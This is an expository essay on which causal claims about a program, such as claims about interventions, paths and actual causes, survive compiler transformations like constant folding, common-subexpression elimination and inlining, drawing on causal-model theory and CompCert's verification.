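# Which causal claims about a program survive compilation and other semantics-preserving changes?

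## What is a causal claim about a program?

A computer program is a list of instructions for turning inputs into outputs. A causal claim about a program says that one part of how it works makes a difference to another. For example, someone might claim that the input affects the output, or that a wrong value in one variable made last night's run crash. Programmers make such claims every time they debug. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note that people routinely talk about cause and effect among variables when they analyze programs. They add that Alan Turing's 1936 account of computability convinced people partly because it was mechanical, with a machine's state causing it to read and write symbols on a tape.

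A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a processor, must preserve what a program observably does but may change nearly everything about how the program does it. A claim about the program's steps can therefore be true of the source code but false of the code that runs. Philosophers face the same problem with logical causation, the idea that one mathematical or computational fact can cause another.

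### Function, program and run

The function a program computes is the mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of the steps that produce it. The program is a particular set of instructions, and a run is one execution of those instructions on one input. Infinitely many programs compute the same function, and each program has one possible run for each input.

Logicians have an old pair of words for the gap between a function and a program. In set theory a function is a set of argument-value pairs, so two functions with the same pairs are the same function. The lambda calculus, a notation for defining and applying functions, treats a function as a rule for getting from argument to value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) illustrates the difference with "add one" and "add two, then subtract one", which share all their pairs and look like different rules.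 The set view is called extensional and the rule view intensional. By extension, a claim about a program is extensional if its truth depends only on the function computed, and intensional if its truth can differ between two programs that compute the same function. (Philosophers of language use "intensional" for something else, namely sameness across all possible worlds. Arithmetic does not vary between worlds, so in their sense the two adding rules are intensionally the same.)

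A semantics-preserving transformation rewrites a program without changing its observable behaviour, but what counts as observable has to be specified. *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2026) requires the old and new programs to define the same mapping from inputs to outputs. Someone who cares about running time or memory use will want a definition that includes those too.

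The two small programs below each take an integer x and return an integer y. The symbol ":=" means "work out the right-hand side and store the result in the variable on the left".

```
Program A            Program B

u := x + 1           w := x + 2
v := u * u           y := x * w
y := v - 1
```

Program A computes (x + 1)² − 1, and program B computes x(x + 2). On the input 3, A stores 4, then 16, then 15, while B stores 5, then 15. Both expressions equal x² + 2x, so the programs return the same output for every integer. An extensional claim depends only on a program's inputs and outputs, so any that is true of A is also true of B. One example is "Raising the input from 3 to 5 raises the output from 15 to 35." The claim "The program squares a number as an intermediate step" is not extensional, because it is true of A but not of B.

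### Graphs, models and interventions

A computational graph has a program's variables as its nodes and an arrow from each variable to those computed directly from it. The graph of A is a single chain from x to u to v to y. In the graph of B, x has arrows to w and y, and w has an arrow to y.

A graph shows which variables depend on which, but not how. A structural causal model (also called a structural equation model) consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, an equation that determines its value from the values of its parents in the graph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. The gas level depends on whether the gas is connected and where the knob is set. The flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat is cooked depends on the flame and on whether anyone put the meat on. If the knob is set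 to high and everything else is in place, the flame is high and the meat is well done.

These equations are causal, rather than a record of which values go together, because of how they treat interventions. An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever would normally have set it, and leaves every other equation in force. If we set the flame to low by some independent means, the meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays high because it is upstream of the flame. In the model, we replace the equation for the flame with "flame = low" and solve again.

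This scheme extends easily to programs once intervening on code is defined exactly. The philosopher Thomas Icard defined it for Turing machines in *From Programs to Causal Models* (2017), treating the tape of these idealised computers as a store of infinitely many variables. An intervention chooses some variables and a value for each, then modifies the program. Extra instructions at the start write the chosen values, and a check before each later instruction detects whether it would change a chosen variable. If it would, the machine carries out the rest of the instruction but leaves that variable's value unchanged. Ibeling and Icard give a shorter version in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* (2018), in which the modified program first sets the variables, then runs while ignoring any writes to them.

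The table gives the outputs of the two programs, first untouched and then under three interventions.

| Input x | A or B, untouched | A with u set to 6 | A with v set to 10 | B with w set to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 35 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 35 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 15 | 35 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 35 | 35 | 9 | 15 |

Setting u to 6 gives it the value it has on input 5, and the output is 35, the same as for that input. Setting v to 10 is stranger, because v is always a perfect square in an untouched run. The output is then 9, which neither program returns for any integer input.

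The setting of v in A gives 9 for every input, but no single setting of w does that in B. On the input 3, B returns 9 if w is set to 3. On the input 2, no setting of w works, because no integer doubled is 9, and on the input 0, B returns 0 whatever w is. The only way to get the same effect in B without changing x is to set y itself to 9.

Interventions can distinguish two programs that compute the same function, even when they set variables only to values that some input would produce. Geiger and colleagues define an interchange intervention as one that fixes a variable to the value it would take on some other input. Setting u to 6 qualifies, but setting v to 10 does not. Setting w to 3 in program B also qualifies, because the input 1 gives w that value. Yet on the input 3, this intervention makes B output 9, which no input produces without an intervention. B's last line uses the input both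 directly and through w, and the intervention gives w a value that doesn't match the input used directly. This can't happen in A, where the input affects the output only through u.

### Where programs and equations part ways

Running a modified program differs slightly from solving a modified set of equations. In Icard's example, two neighbours, Bea and Cam, would each help Alf if he were in trouble, unless the other was already helping. A short program checks whether Cam is helping and, if not, records that Bea intends to help. It then does the same with the names swapped, and finally turns both intentions into actions. If we intervene to put Alf in trouble, both neighbours help. If we also hold "Bea helps" true from the start, Cam stays at home, because the program finds that Bea is already helping. The second intervention changes what Cam does even though Bea would have helped without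 it.

In a structural equation model, holding a variable at the value it would have taken anyway changes nothing else. This principle is called composition. It fails for programs because the intervention fixes the value for the whole run, whereas the variable would otherwise have reached it only near the end.

A program can test whether one of its variables is being held fixed by flipping the variable, checking whether its value changed, and flipping it back. Ibeling and Icard use this test to build, for any finite set of "if this were so, that would be so" statements consistent with a few weak axioms, a program that makes all the statements true. A program's behavior without intervention therefore puts very little limit, by itself, on how it behaves when someone intervenes.

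Programs A and B contain no such tricks. Each program assigns every variable once, using only variables that already have values. *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (Ibeling and Icard, 2019) considers programs of roughly this kind, which write each variable at most once, do not react to the mere fact that a variable is held at its actual value, and have variables that can be ordered in time so that influence runs only forwards. It proves that every such program has a matching structural equation model with computable equations, and every such model has a matching program, where "matching" means that the two agree under every computable intervention. It is therefore safe to treat A and B as causal models and to read ":=" as an equation.

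### Direct causes

Arrows in a computational graph come from the program's text. Icard defines an arrow by the effects of interventions. Variable Xi is a direct cause of variable Xj if there are two interventions that fix every variable except Xj, differ only in the value they give Xi, and leave Xj with different values.

In program B, holding w at 5 and changing x from 3 to 4 changes y from 15 to 20, so x is a direct cause of y. In program A, we must also hold u and v fixed, and with v fixed the last line returns v − 1 whatever the value of x, so x affects y only through intermediaries. The two programs compute the same function, but x is a direct cause of y only in B, so directness is intensional.

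Whether one variable is a direct cause of another also depends on the choice of variables, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses for causal models in general. Rewriting A as the single line y := (x + 1) * (x + 1) − 1 makes x a direct cause of y. The rewrite removes the names of the intermediate variables but changes no arithmetic that a reader would care about.

For small programs, the arrows in the text and the arrows defined by intervention usually coincide. They differ when a line mentions a variable that has no effect on the result. If the last line of A were y := v − 1 + 0 * x, the text would contain an arrow from x to y, but no pair of interventions would reveal a direct effect. This term is easy to spot, but Icard proves that no general method exists for detecting such terms. Direct causation is only semi-decidable. A search through all pairs of interventions will eventually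 find a pair that makes a difference if one exists, but may run forever if none does. No algorithm can do better, because any program can be embedded in a larger one that runs it on the value of X1 and writes the result into X2. X1 is then a direct cause of X2 exactly when the embedded program computes a non-constant function, which no algorithm can decide for every program.

His other result concerns which graphs can occur. A graph is computably enumerable if some program can list its arrows, perhaps without ever finishing. The causal graph of any program is computably enumerable, because the search just described will list its arrows. Conversely, every computably enumerable graph is the causal graph of some program. That program finds the first two variables that aren't zero, uses the value of one of them to decide the order of the pair, and starts listing the arrows of the desired graph.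 If the arrow for that ordered pair appears, the program copies one variable into the other and halts. If the arrow never appears, the program never halts, and no difference ever shows. Causal graphs can therefore contain cycles, as the one for the neighbours' program does. If all the programs for a particular function share some causal structure, the reason must be the function itself or a restriction on which programs are counted.

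Here, "cause" means only that one thing makes a difference to another, whether or not a physical process connects them. Icard concedes that his arrows blur distinctions people ordinarily draw. His framework treats "if the vase had dropped, it would have broken" and "if the vase had been turquoise, it would have been blue" in the same way, although only the first is causal. He considers this convenient. For a reader who doubts that squaring a number can cause anything, it is a reason to remember that these claims are about a model, and that they apply to a physical computer only so far as the computer is built to match that model.

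### Five kinds of claim

People say quite different things when they call something in a program a cause, and the differences decide what a rewriting can disturb.

The simplest causal claim about a program is that its input affects its output, meaning that there are two inputs on which it returns different results when nothing inside it is held fixed. Whether this is true depends only on the function the program computes. Ibeling and Icard define a broader relation of influence, in which X influences Y if changing X changes Y in some context, where the context may itself be an intervention on other variables. Under that definition, whether the input influences the output can also depend on the program's internals.

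Next are claims that an internal variable affects the output. In program A, setting u or v to different values gives different results. Program B has no u or v to set. It is harder to decide whether something in B should count as the same variable under another name, and comparing names can't settle it.

A path claim attributes an effect to a particular route. When x goes from 3 to 5, y goes from 15 to 35 in both programs. In A, the whole rise of 20 passes through u, because if u is held at 4, y stays at 15 however much x changes. In B, if w is held at 5 while x changes, y reaches 25, a rise of 10 by the direct route. If w responds to the change but the last line still receives the old x, y reaches 21, a rise of 6 through w. The remaining 4 appears only when both routes are open. The question of how the effect divides between two routes therefore applies to B but not to A, which has only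 one route.

A claim about an actual cause is a claim that, in one run, a particular event brought about a particular outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) contrasts "the drought caused the famine", which relates two particular happenings, with "how much I water my plant influences how tall it grows", which relates two variables. One can't read claims of the first kind directly off a graph. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window, and Billy would have thrown his if she hadn't. We can write this as a program that sets b := 1 − s and then window := max(b, s), where s and b are 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, respectively, and 0 if they don't. The window breaks whichever value s has, so the program computes a constant function. Still, nearly everybody says that Suzy's throw broke the window. One standard analysis, which the encyclopedia's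 entry on causal models adapts from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, counts her throw as a cause because, with b held fixed at its actual value of 0, the window would have survived if s had been 0. The program window := 1 computes the same function, but it doesn't contain b, so b can't be held fixed.

The most ambitious claim is that a system runs a given algorithm, for example that it squares and subtracts, as A does, rather than multiplying x by x + 2. Geiger and colleagues treat this as a causal claim too. On their account, a system implements an algorithm only if, under a suitable mapping between the two, interventions on the algorithm's variables correspond to operations on the system with matching effects. They don't count recursive functions, a standard mathematical definition of what is computable, as a model of computation in the relevant sense, because these capture the computable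 functions only extensionally, as pairings of inputs with outputs. Opponents of the view include the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, who denies that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation. Which algorithms a system implements also depends on which mappings one allows. If one allows too many, almost any system may count as implementing almost any algorithm.

If the input affects the output in one program for a function, it does so in every program for that function. The other kinds of claim refer to something inside the program. Some of them are true of only one of A and B, but others are true of both. For example, in both programs, the input being 3 is an actual cause of the output being 15. Which causal claims hold of every program that computes the same function, and which hold of only some?

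## What do compiler transformations do to causal claims?

Compiler writers have many ways to rewrite a program without changing what it does, and they have proved some of them correct. The best-known proofs are for CompCert, a C compiler. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) describes the part of CompCert that generates PowerPC instructions and a machine-checked proof that those instructions behave as the source program prescribes.

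### What CompCert's theorem covers

"Behave" here refers only to observable behaviour, which consists of whether and how a run ends and a trace of its inputs and outputs. A run can finish with an exit code, continue forever or "go wrong" by attempting an undefined operation such as dividing by zero. The trace lists the program's calls to external functions, such as system calls, with the values passed in each direction. Observable behaviour excludes running time, memory use and the values of internal variables. If we compile program A, the theorem guarantees that the input 3 still produces 15, but not that any register ever contains 4 or 16.

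According to CompCert's manual, the compiled program's behaviour "improves on" one of the behaviours the source program allows. Removing a crash can count as an improvement. Leroy gives the example of a program that performs a division and never uses the result. If the divisor is zero, the source program goes wrong, but an optimiser may delete the division, which also removes the crash. "An input of 0 crashes the program" can therefore be true of the source and false of the compiled code, even though the claim mentions only an input and an outcome. CompCert's correctness theorem permits this because it guarantees nothing about source runs that go wrong.

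Other choices of what to observe are possible. *Mechanized semantics* (2010) counts the whole final state of a run as observable, for a small teaching language. Under that standard, an optimiser can't change a variable's final value, even if the program never reads it.

Correctness proofs of this sort compare the behaviours that two programs can have. *QED at Large* (2020) informally describes a forward simulation as one where the target program can do anything the source program could do. In a backward simulation, the source program could do anything the target program can. A compiler that satisfies both makes the two programs indistinguishable from outside, but this is too strict a requirement for a C compiler, because C leaves some choices open and the compiler has to settle them. Leroy proves forward simulation for runs that don't go wrong, since it is easier, and proves separately that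 the PowerPC code is deterministic. Backward simulation follows, because the compiled program's only possible behaviour must then be the source program's behaviour.

Cohen (2016), in *Renaming Global Variables in C Mechanically Proved Correct*, gives an example of a program that loses a behaviour. The source returns `printf("A") + printf("B")`. C doesn't specify which call runs first, so the program may print AB or BA. After the "extract variable" refactoring is applied twice, the program stores the result of the first call in `r1`, then that of the second in `r2`, and returns `r1 + r2`, so it can print only AB. There is a backward simulation but no forward one. Cohen calls this relaxed preservation, as opposed to strict preservation, where the two sets of behaviours are equal.

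A claim that holds for every possible execution of the source program, such as that it prints each letter exactly once, survives such a change, but the claim that the order of evaluation affects the output does not. The change can also introduce a dependence. Suppose a source program ignores its input and may print either 0 or 1. A compiled version that prints the last binary digit of the input does nothing the source couldn't do, so backward simulation holds, but its input now affects its output. The programs below are all deterministic, so this complication doesn't arise.

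CompCert's proof method is in some ways stricter than the theorem it proves. *Denotation-based Compositional Compiler Verification* (2024) points out that the method matches observable events one to one, which makes it hard to verify a transformation that rearranges print statements.

### Matching the steps

To prove a forward simulation, Leroy defines a relation between the states of the two programs. A state consists of the current values of the variables and the point that execution has reached. The relation must hold between the initial states. Whenever it holds and the source program takes a step, the compiled program must be able to reach a state where it holds again, with the same inputs and outputs. Related final states must have the same exit code. By induction, the two runs then agree to the end.

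One source step may correspond to one compiled step, to several or to none, because compilers insert and remove instructions. If steps could always correspond to none, the source program could loop silently forever while the compiled program took no steps, and every source step would still count as matched. Leroy rules this out by requiring a quantity that decreases each time the compiled program takes no step and that can't decrease forever.

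The final theorem leaves out internal values, but the relation still constrains them, by different amounts for different transformations. In constant propagation and common-subexpression elimination, matching states have identical register contents, though different instructions may have put them there. Register allocation assigns a program's variables to the processor's few registers, so several variables have to share a register at different times, and the contents can't all match. Leroy therefore requires agreement only on live variables, meaning those whose current values the program may still use. He justifies this by noting that a dead variable's value could be replaced with any other without harm, which is a causal claim that the compiler's correctness depends on.

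The same proof also shows which interventions a transformation respects. Suppose we pause both programs in matching states and overwrite a variable in each. If the new states still match, the induction continues from there and the two runs end alike. Otherwise there is no guarantee. In constant propagation, matching states must give each variable the value that the compiler's analysis predicted for it. Giving a supposedly constant variable some other value breaks the match at once. (This covers a single overwriting. If we hold a variable fixed for the whole run, the states must also match again after every later write that we block.)

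### Renaming, splitting and copying

CompCert's *Module Compiler* lists inlining, constant propagation, common-subexpression elimination and dead-code elimination among its passes. These and other standard transformations differ greatly in how much of a program's causal structure they change.

Renaming is the least disruptive transformation. It pairs the nodes of the two graphs one to one and keeps the arrows unchanged, so all five kinds of claim survive once we translate the names. But it is hard to find everything that uses the old name. In one of Cohen's examples, a main program has a global variable `a` and calls a library whose source code is unavailable. If the library writes to `a`, renaming the variable only in the main program removes an arrow that never appeared in the program's text. His proof therefore assumes that no outside code uses the old name or the new one. His tool also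 does not rename volatile variables, which are meant to be shared with the outside world.

Static single assignment form, which many compilers use internally, gives every assignment its own variable. Suppose program A had used one variable s in place of both u and v:

```
s := x + 1
s := s * s
y := s - 1
```

The transformation renames s to s1 in the first assignment and s2 in the second, which gives us program A with different variable names. (Where two branches of a program meet, an extra assignment picks the version from the branch that ran.) The node for s has split into two. Holding s at 6 throughout the run gives 5 on every input, and setting both s1 and s2 to 6 in the new program has the same effect. Setting only s1 to 6 gives 35 on every input, and the only way to get that by holding s fixed is to hold it at 36. Claims about s therefore survive as claims about all its versions together,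 and we can now also make claims about individual versions. For claims about actual causes, we must first say which assignment to s we mean, since on the input 3 the variable s is 4 and later 16.

Inlining replaces a function call with a copy of the function's body. Say a function stores the square of its argument in a local variable r and returns it, and a program adds the results of two calls to that function. Holding r at 9 makes both calls return 9, for a total of 18. After inlining, we have to set two variables, r1 and r2, to get the same effect. If we had treated the r in each call as a separate variable from the start, inlining would only rename variables. But inlining does rule out a less common intervention, replacing the function itself. Patching the squaring function in a running program changes every call in the original but none of the inlined copies.

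Loop unrolling also makes copies. Consider a loop that adds x to a running total three times:

```
i := 1;  s := 0
while i <= 3:
    s := s + x
    i := i + 1
y := s
```

Full unrolling writes out the addition three times and deletes the counter i. Claims about s survive in the same way as under single assignment, but claims about i do not. In the original program, holding i at 4 prevents any addition, so y is 0, and holding it at 3 makes the loop run forever. No variable in the unrolled program has either effect. Loop rotation, which *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) shows how to verify, is a milder change. It duplicates the loop's test so that one copy runs before the loop and the other runs after each pass. Forcing the loop to run forever may then take two interventions instead of one.

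Refactoring tools often add variables where compilers would remove them. Horpácsi, Kőszegi and Horváth (2017), in *Trustworthy Refactoring via Decomposition and Schemes*, note that extracting an expression into a new variable extends the program's flow and dependency graphs. Their main example, in Erlang, turns the constant 2 inside a function into an extra argument. Callers can then set this value, which makes it a possible cause.

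Adding a variable that nothing else uses can still change how a program behaves. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) describes a snippet that aborts the run unless a new variable x is 0, and then sets x to 1. If x starts at 0, the snippet is harmless when it runs once, but inside a loop it aborts the run on the second pass. A plain assignment to a new variable, with no test, is safe anywhere.

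### Removing code

Dead-code elimination deletes assignments whose results can't reach an output. The deleted variables had no effect on the output, so the deletion removes no true claim that they did. It does remove claims about what affected those variables.

Compilers also delete branches that no ordinary run enters, including some that an intervention could reach. Suppose a program sets `debug` to 0 and later prints extra information if `debug` is 1. No input triggers the extra printing, but an intervention that sets `debug` to 1 does, unless the compiler has removed the branch. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) reports a correctness checker that was too strict about unreachable code. It required proof that observable variables had the same values in both programs at every halt instruction. The repaired checker requires this only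 at halt instructions that execution can reach. That is the right standard for ordinary runs, but it excludes halts that only an intervention would reach.

Constant folding does at compile time whatever arithmetic doesn't depend on the input. For example, it can turn the program on the left into the one on the right:

```
width := 4                      width := 4
area := width * width + x       area := 16 + x
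```

On the input 3, `width` is 4 and the area is 19 in both the original and the folded program. CompCert's constant propagation, a more general version of folding, keeps the program's control-flow graph, which records the instructions that can follow each instruction. But folding removes the arrow from `width` to `area` in the computational graph. If we set `width` to 5, the area is 28 in the original and 19 after folding. Claims about the effect of `x` survive, as do claims about any route from `x` that avoids the constants, but the claim that the area was 19 because the width was 4 does not survive.

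### Merging two calls

Common-subexpression elimination finds places where a program computes the same thing twice and makes it do so only once. Suppose g is a function with no side effects, so calling it only returns a value, and g(3) = 7.

```
Source            Merged            Simplified

a := g(x)         t := g(x)         y := 0
b := g(x)         y := t - t
y := a - b
```

All three programs return 0 on every input. In the source program, if x is 3 and we set a to 9, b is still 7 and y becomes 2. In the merged program, the only internal variable is t, and setting it to 9 gives 9 − 9 = 0. The simplified program has no internal variables to set and never calls g.

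The source program's graph has arrows from x to a and b, and from each of those to y. Merging a and b into t leaves only two arrows, from x to t and from t to y. The arrow from t to y is there only because t appears in the expression for y. Under Icard's definition, t is not a direct cause of y, because t − t is 0 whatever the value of t.

The claim that a affects y is true of the source program but has no counterpart in the merged program. Neither do claims about separate paths. If g(4) = 10, changing x from 3 to 4 in the source program raises y by 3 through a and lowers it by 3 through b, so the two effects cancel. The merged program has a single path, and the change has no effect through it.

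Merging even changes whether the input is an actual cause of the output. On Halpern's analysis, we may hold b at its actual value of 7 while asking what would have happened if x had been 4. Then a would have been 10 and y would have been 3, so x being 3 is an actual cause of y being 0 in the source program. It is not an actual cause in the merged program, because changing x would not change y, whichever variables we held at their actual values.

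Merging preserves every intervention that gives a and b the same value and eliminates the rest. For example, setting t to 9 corresponds to setting both a and b to 9 in the source program, which also gives 0.

CompCert reaches the merged form in stages. It first replaces the repeated computation with a copy, `b := a`. Setting b to 9 still gives 7 − 9 = −2, as in the source, but setting a to 9 now changes b as well and gives 0. At this stage a is a cause of b, which it never was before. Register allocation may later put a and b in the same register, and the copy then becomes an instruction that does nothing. (For Leroy's version of the pass, g would have to be a basic operation such as a multiplication. His analysis discards its stored equations at every function call, because merging across calls often makes register allocation worse.)

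Asking what would happen if a were 9 when g(3) is 7 has practical use, because people can cause such mismatches in real hardware. In a fault attack, someone disturbs a chip, for instance with a voltage glitch, so that it stores a wrong value. One defence is to compute an important value twice and raise an alarm if the results differ. This relies on the claim that corrupting one copy doesn't affect the other, and a compiler that merges the two computations makes that claim false without changing any normal run. *Secure Optimization Through Opaque Observations* (2021) describes a long-running conflict between such defences and compilers, which are built in large part to remove redundant code.

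Making the values observable doesn't guarantee that their computations stay independent. In a CompCert-style semantics published by the French laboratory IRISA, a trace can include annotations that record the values of chosen variables, and the compiler must preserve those values. But if we annotate a and b, the merged program can report t twice, and the trace will still show 7 and 7. *Reconciling Optimization with Secure Compilation* (Vu, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that lets programmers declare observations and makes them opaque to the optimiser, so that the optimiser preserves them and their required order. The method works with an existing production compiler and needs no change to its optimisation passes.

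### Algebra, specialisation and tables

Replacing program A with program B is an algebraic simplification, and after it we can no longer make the claims about u and v, the single route from input to output, and the squaring step. Replacing `t - t` with 0 is another algebraic simplification, and it leaves no internal variables.

Whether an algebraic rewriting preserves a program's function depends on the kind of number the program uses. Programs A and B agree on all integers but not on floating-point numbers, which computers store to a limited number of digits. If x is 10⁻²⁰, x + 1 rounds to 1 in standard double precision, so A returns 0 while B returns 2 × 10⁻²⁰.

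Partial evaluation specialises a program to inputs known in advance, which can remove causal claims about those inputs. Suppose a program raises x to the power n, using a loop that depends on n. When x = 2, changing n from 3 to 2 lowers the output from 8 to 4. Specialising the program to n = 3 produces `y := x * x * x`. This program is a function of x alone, so we can't state the claim about n for it.

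A lookup table stores the answer for every possible input, so a program that uses one only has to find the right entry. Replacing a computation with a lookup table keeps its inputs and output but removes all its intermediate steps.

The table below shows how much each transformation preserves, for programs that don't crash. "All" means that every true claim of that kind remains true, provided we match up the variables and set split or copied ones together. "Some" means that the transformation can make claims about particular variables false or impossible to state. "None" means that it can do this to every claim of that kind about the program's internal steps. In the last column, an algorithm means the operations in the program's text, so a looser definition would give more favourable entries.

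| Transformation | Effect on nodes and arrows | Input affects output | Internal variable | Path | Actual cause | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Relabels nodes | All | All | All | All | All |
| Static single assignment | Splits a variable by assignment | All | All | All | All | All |
| Inlining | Copies a function's variables for each call | All | All | All | All | All |
| Loop unrolling | Copies the loop's body, may delete its counter | All | Some | Some | Some | Some |
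| Dead-code elimination | Deletes unused variables and unreachable branches | All | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Constant folding | Deletes arrows that leave constants | All | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Common-subexpression elimination | Merges variables with equal values | All | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Algebraic simplification | Deletes, adds and reroutes | All | None | None | Some | None |
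| Partial evaluation | Deletes known inputs and steps that depend only on them | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Lookup table | Deletes every intermediate variable | All | None | None | Some | None |

### Two limits

The column for inputs and outputs follows because claims about them are extensional. If P and Q compute the same function f, setting the input to x gives f(x) in both. So a claim that depends only on these values, with nothing inside the program held fixed, is true of both programs or of neither, whatever transformations turned P into Q.

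This doesn't cover the claim that x being 3 was an actual cause of y being 0 in the merging example. That claim names only an input and an output, but the test for it holds b fixed.

At the other extreme, a lookup table can remove every intermediate step from any program that has finitely many possible inputs and finishes on all of them. Running the program on each input and storing the results in a table T gives the one-line program `y := T[x]`, which computes the same function with no variable between x and y. For program A on inputs from 0 to 5, the table is 0, 3, 8, 15, 24, 35. If the table is in memory, its cells are variables too, and setting T[3] to 0 changes the output on input 3. But the cells are not intermediate steps, because x has no effect on them.

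Tables quickly become impractical. A table with 32-bit inputs and outputs takes about 17 gigabytes, and one with 64-bit inputs and outputs takes about 150 billion gigabytes. No finite table can cover a program that accepts every integer. The nearest equivalent is a language in which f is a single built-in operation, but this doesn't specify how the machine carries out that operation. Still, for programs with finitely many possible inputs, no claim that some intermediate step affects the output survives every transformation that is required to preserve only the function computed.

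### Correctness relative to an abstraction

One can ask a transformation to preserve more than the function computed, and Cousot and Cousot (2002), in *Systematic Design of Program Transformation Frameworks by Abstract Interpretation*, provide a general way to say how much more. They start from a program's traces, which in their framework record every step of a run. Each state in a trace contains the values of all the variables and the next command. An abstraction, written α, takes the set of all these traces and keeps only what an observer is supposed to see. If S(P) is the set of traces of program P, a transformation t is correct relative to α when

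α(S(P)) = α(S(t(P))) for every program P.

Cousot and Cousot treat the choice of the abstraction α as part of stating the problem, and they choose a different α for each of their examples. For constant propagation, α discards the commands and keeps the sequence of variable values. For partial evaluation, it keeps only the runs that start with the known input values, and in those runs only the variables whose values are still unknown. When they add run-time checks to a program, they require only that the modified program's observed behaviours be among those of the original, since the purpose of a check is to stop some runs. They treat speed separately, with an abstraction that counts the elementary operations in each trace.

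CompCert's input-output traces are another choice of α in this scheme, and the function a program computes is a coarser choice. An even coarser α could record only whether the number a program prints is prime, and it would then be correct to replace a program that prints 7 with one that prints 11. Leroy uses this example to show how preserving a particular specification differs from preserving behaviour.

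If the abstraction α(S(P)) is enough to determine whether a claim is true of P, the claim survives every transformation that is correct relative to α, because the old and new programs have the same abstraction. Otherwise, there are two programs with the same abstraction, and the claim is true of only one of them. Replacing that program with the other is correct relative to α but makes the claim false.

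We can use the abstraction for constant propagation to recover that `width` was 4 when `area` became 19, but not what would have happened if `width` had been 5. The original and folded programs go through the same sequence of values and differ only if we intervene to set `width` to 5. So a record of every value that every variable takes, on every input, is not enough to determine whether the causal claims are true.

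The full traces also include the commands. Cousot and Cousot show that collecting the commands from all of a program's traces gives back the program, apart from code that no run reaches. We can then work out the effect of any intervention that stays within the recovered code. We can't do this for setting `debug` to 1, because it sends the run into a branch that none of the traces contain.

We can protect claims about interventions by adding modified runs to the semantics. For each intervention we care about, we take the program's traces under that intervention and require the abstraction to match there too. Constant folding is then incorrect if the interventions include setting `width`, and merging the two calls is incorrect if they include setting `a` without `b`. Contextual equivalence is a related idea in which the surrounding program makes the interventions. Two fragments are contextually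 equivalent if replacing one with the other never changes the observable behaviour of any surrounding program. A compiler that had to preserve behaviour under separate interventions on every variable would have to give up most of its optimisations.

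## Which interventions must an equivalence between programs respect?

Whether two programs count as the same depends on what an outsider may do to them. Program A squares x + 1 and subtracts 1, while program B multiplies x by x + 2. An outsider who can only choose the input and read the output can't tell them apart, but one who can also hold an internal variable fixed can distinguish them. The table compares three pairs of programs under four outsiders, each able to do everything the ones above can and more.

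| What the outsider can do | A and B | Calling g(x) twice and calling it once | A and A with `u` renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose inputs and read outputs | Same | Same | Same |
| Supply the function g, which may keep a counter | Same | Different | Same |
| Hold internal variables at chosen values | Different | Different | Same |
| Read the program's text | Different | Different | Different |

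Each new power given to outsiders adds a test that two programs must pass to count as equivalent. The earlier tests still apply, so the set of equivalent pairs either shrinks or stays the same.

### Contexts as tests

A context is a program with a hole in it. If C is a context and P is a program fragment, C[P] is the program we get by putting P in the hole. Two fragments P and Q are contextually equivalent if C[P] and C[Q] have the same observable behaviour for every C that makes a complete program out of both. Observing only whether the program terminates is often enough, because a context can turn other differences into a difference in termination, for instance by looping forever if the result is 15.

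Suppose we package A and B as functions. A context can call them on any integer and do what it likes with the results, but it can't reach `u` or `w`, which are local. A and B are therefore contextually equivalent. To let a context intervene on A, we can route each intermediate value through a function that the context supplies:

```
u := h1(x + 1)
v := h2(u * u)
y := v - 1
```

If h1 and h2 return their arguments unchanged, A runs as before. If h1 always returns 6, the context holds `u` at 6. So an intervention on A is an ordinary context for this opened-up version of A.

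Suppose an outsider may hold any of a program's variables at any values and read all the others. Two programs that have the same variables and, like A, assign each variable once are equivalent to this outsider if and only if they compute each variable by the same function of the others. If the functions for some variable differ, the outsider can expose the difference by holding all the other variables at values where the two functions disagree. If all the functions agree, the two programs give the same values whichever lines the outsider overrides. The outsider therefore can't detect a change from `u * u` to a lookup table of squares, which computes the same function, but can detect the replacement of all of A with B.

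In *Counterfactual Causality from First Principles?*, Gössler, Sokolsky and Stefani (2017) call contextual equivalence the standard benchmark for comparing systems and propose that judgements of actual causation should respect it too.

### How a new construct breaks old equivalences

When we merged two calls to g earlier, we assumed that g had no side effects. In a language without assignment, functions have no side effects, so the fragment `g(x) - g(x)` is contextually equivalent to one that stores g(x) in t and returns `t - t`. If we add assignment to the language, a context can supply a g that adds 1 to a counter and returns the new count. The first fragment then returns 1 − 2 = −1, while the second still returns 0. Neither fragment has changed, but the context can now give the two calls different results, much as we did when we set a without setting b.

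Felleisen (1991), in *On the Expressive Power of Programming Languages*, used broken equivalences to measure what a construct adds to a language. Most languages can compute the same functions, so Felleisen instead asked whether a programmer could define the new construct as a macro, a fixed template that replaces each use of the construct and leaves the rest of the program alone. For example, we can replace "repeat s until e" everywhere with "s; while not e do s". He proved that if a new construct lets contexts distinguish two old fragments that used to be equivalent, no macro can define it.

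The proof is by contradiction. Let P and Q be equivalent programs in the old language, and let C be a context that uses the new construct, such that C[P] terminates and C[Q] doesn't. Suppose a macro could define the construct. Expanding the macro in C[P] turns C into a context D in the old language and leaves P unchanged, since P doesn't use the construct. Expanding it in C[Q] gives D[Q], with the same D, because the macro's template doesn't depend on the rest of the program. Expansion doesn't change whether a program terminates, so D[P] terminates and D[Q] doesn't. This contradicts the assumption that P and Q are equivalent in the old language.

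Therefore, no macro can add assignment to a language that lacks it. A programmer who wants a counter in such a language has to pass its value into and out of every function that might use it, which means reorganising the whole program.

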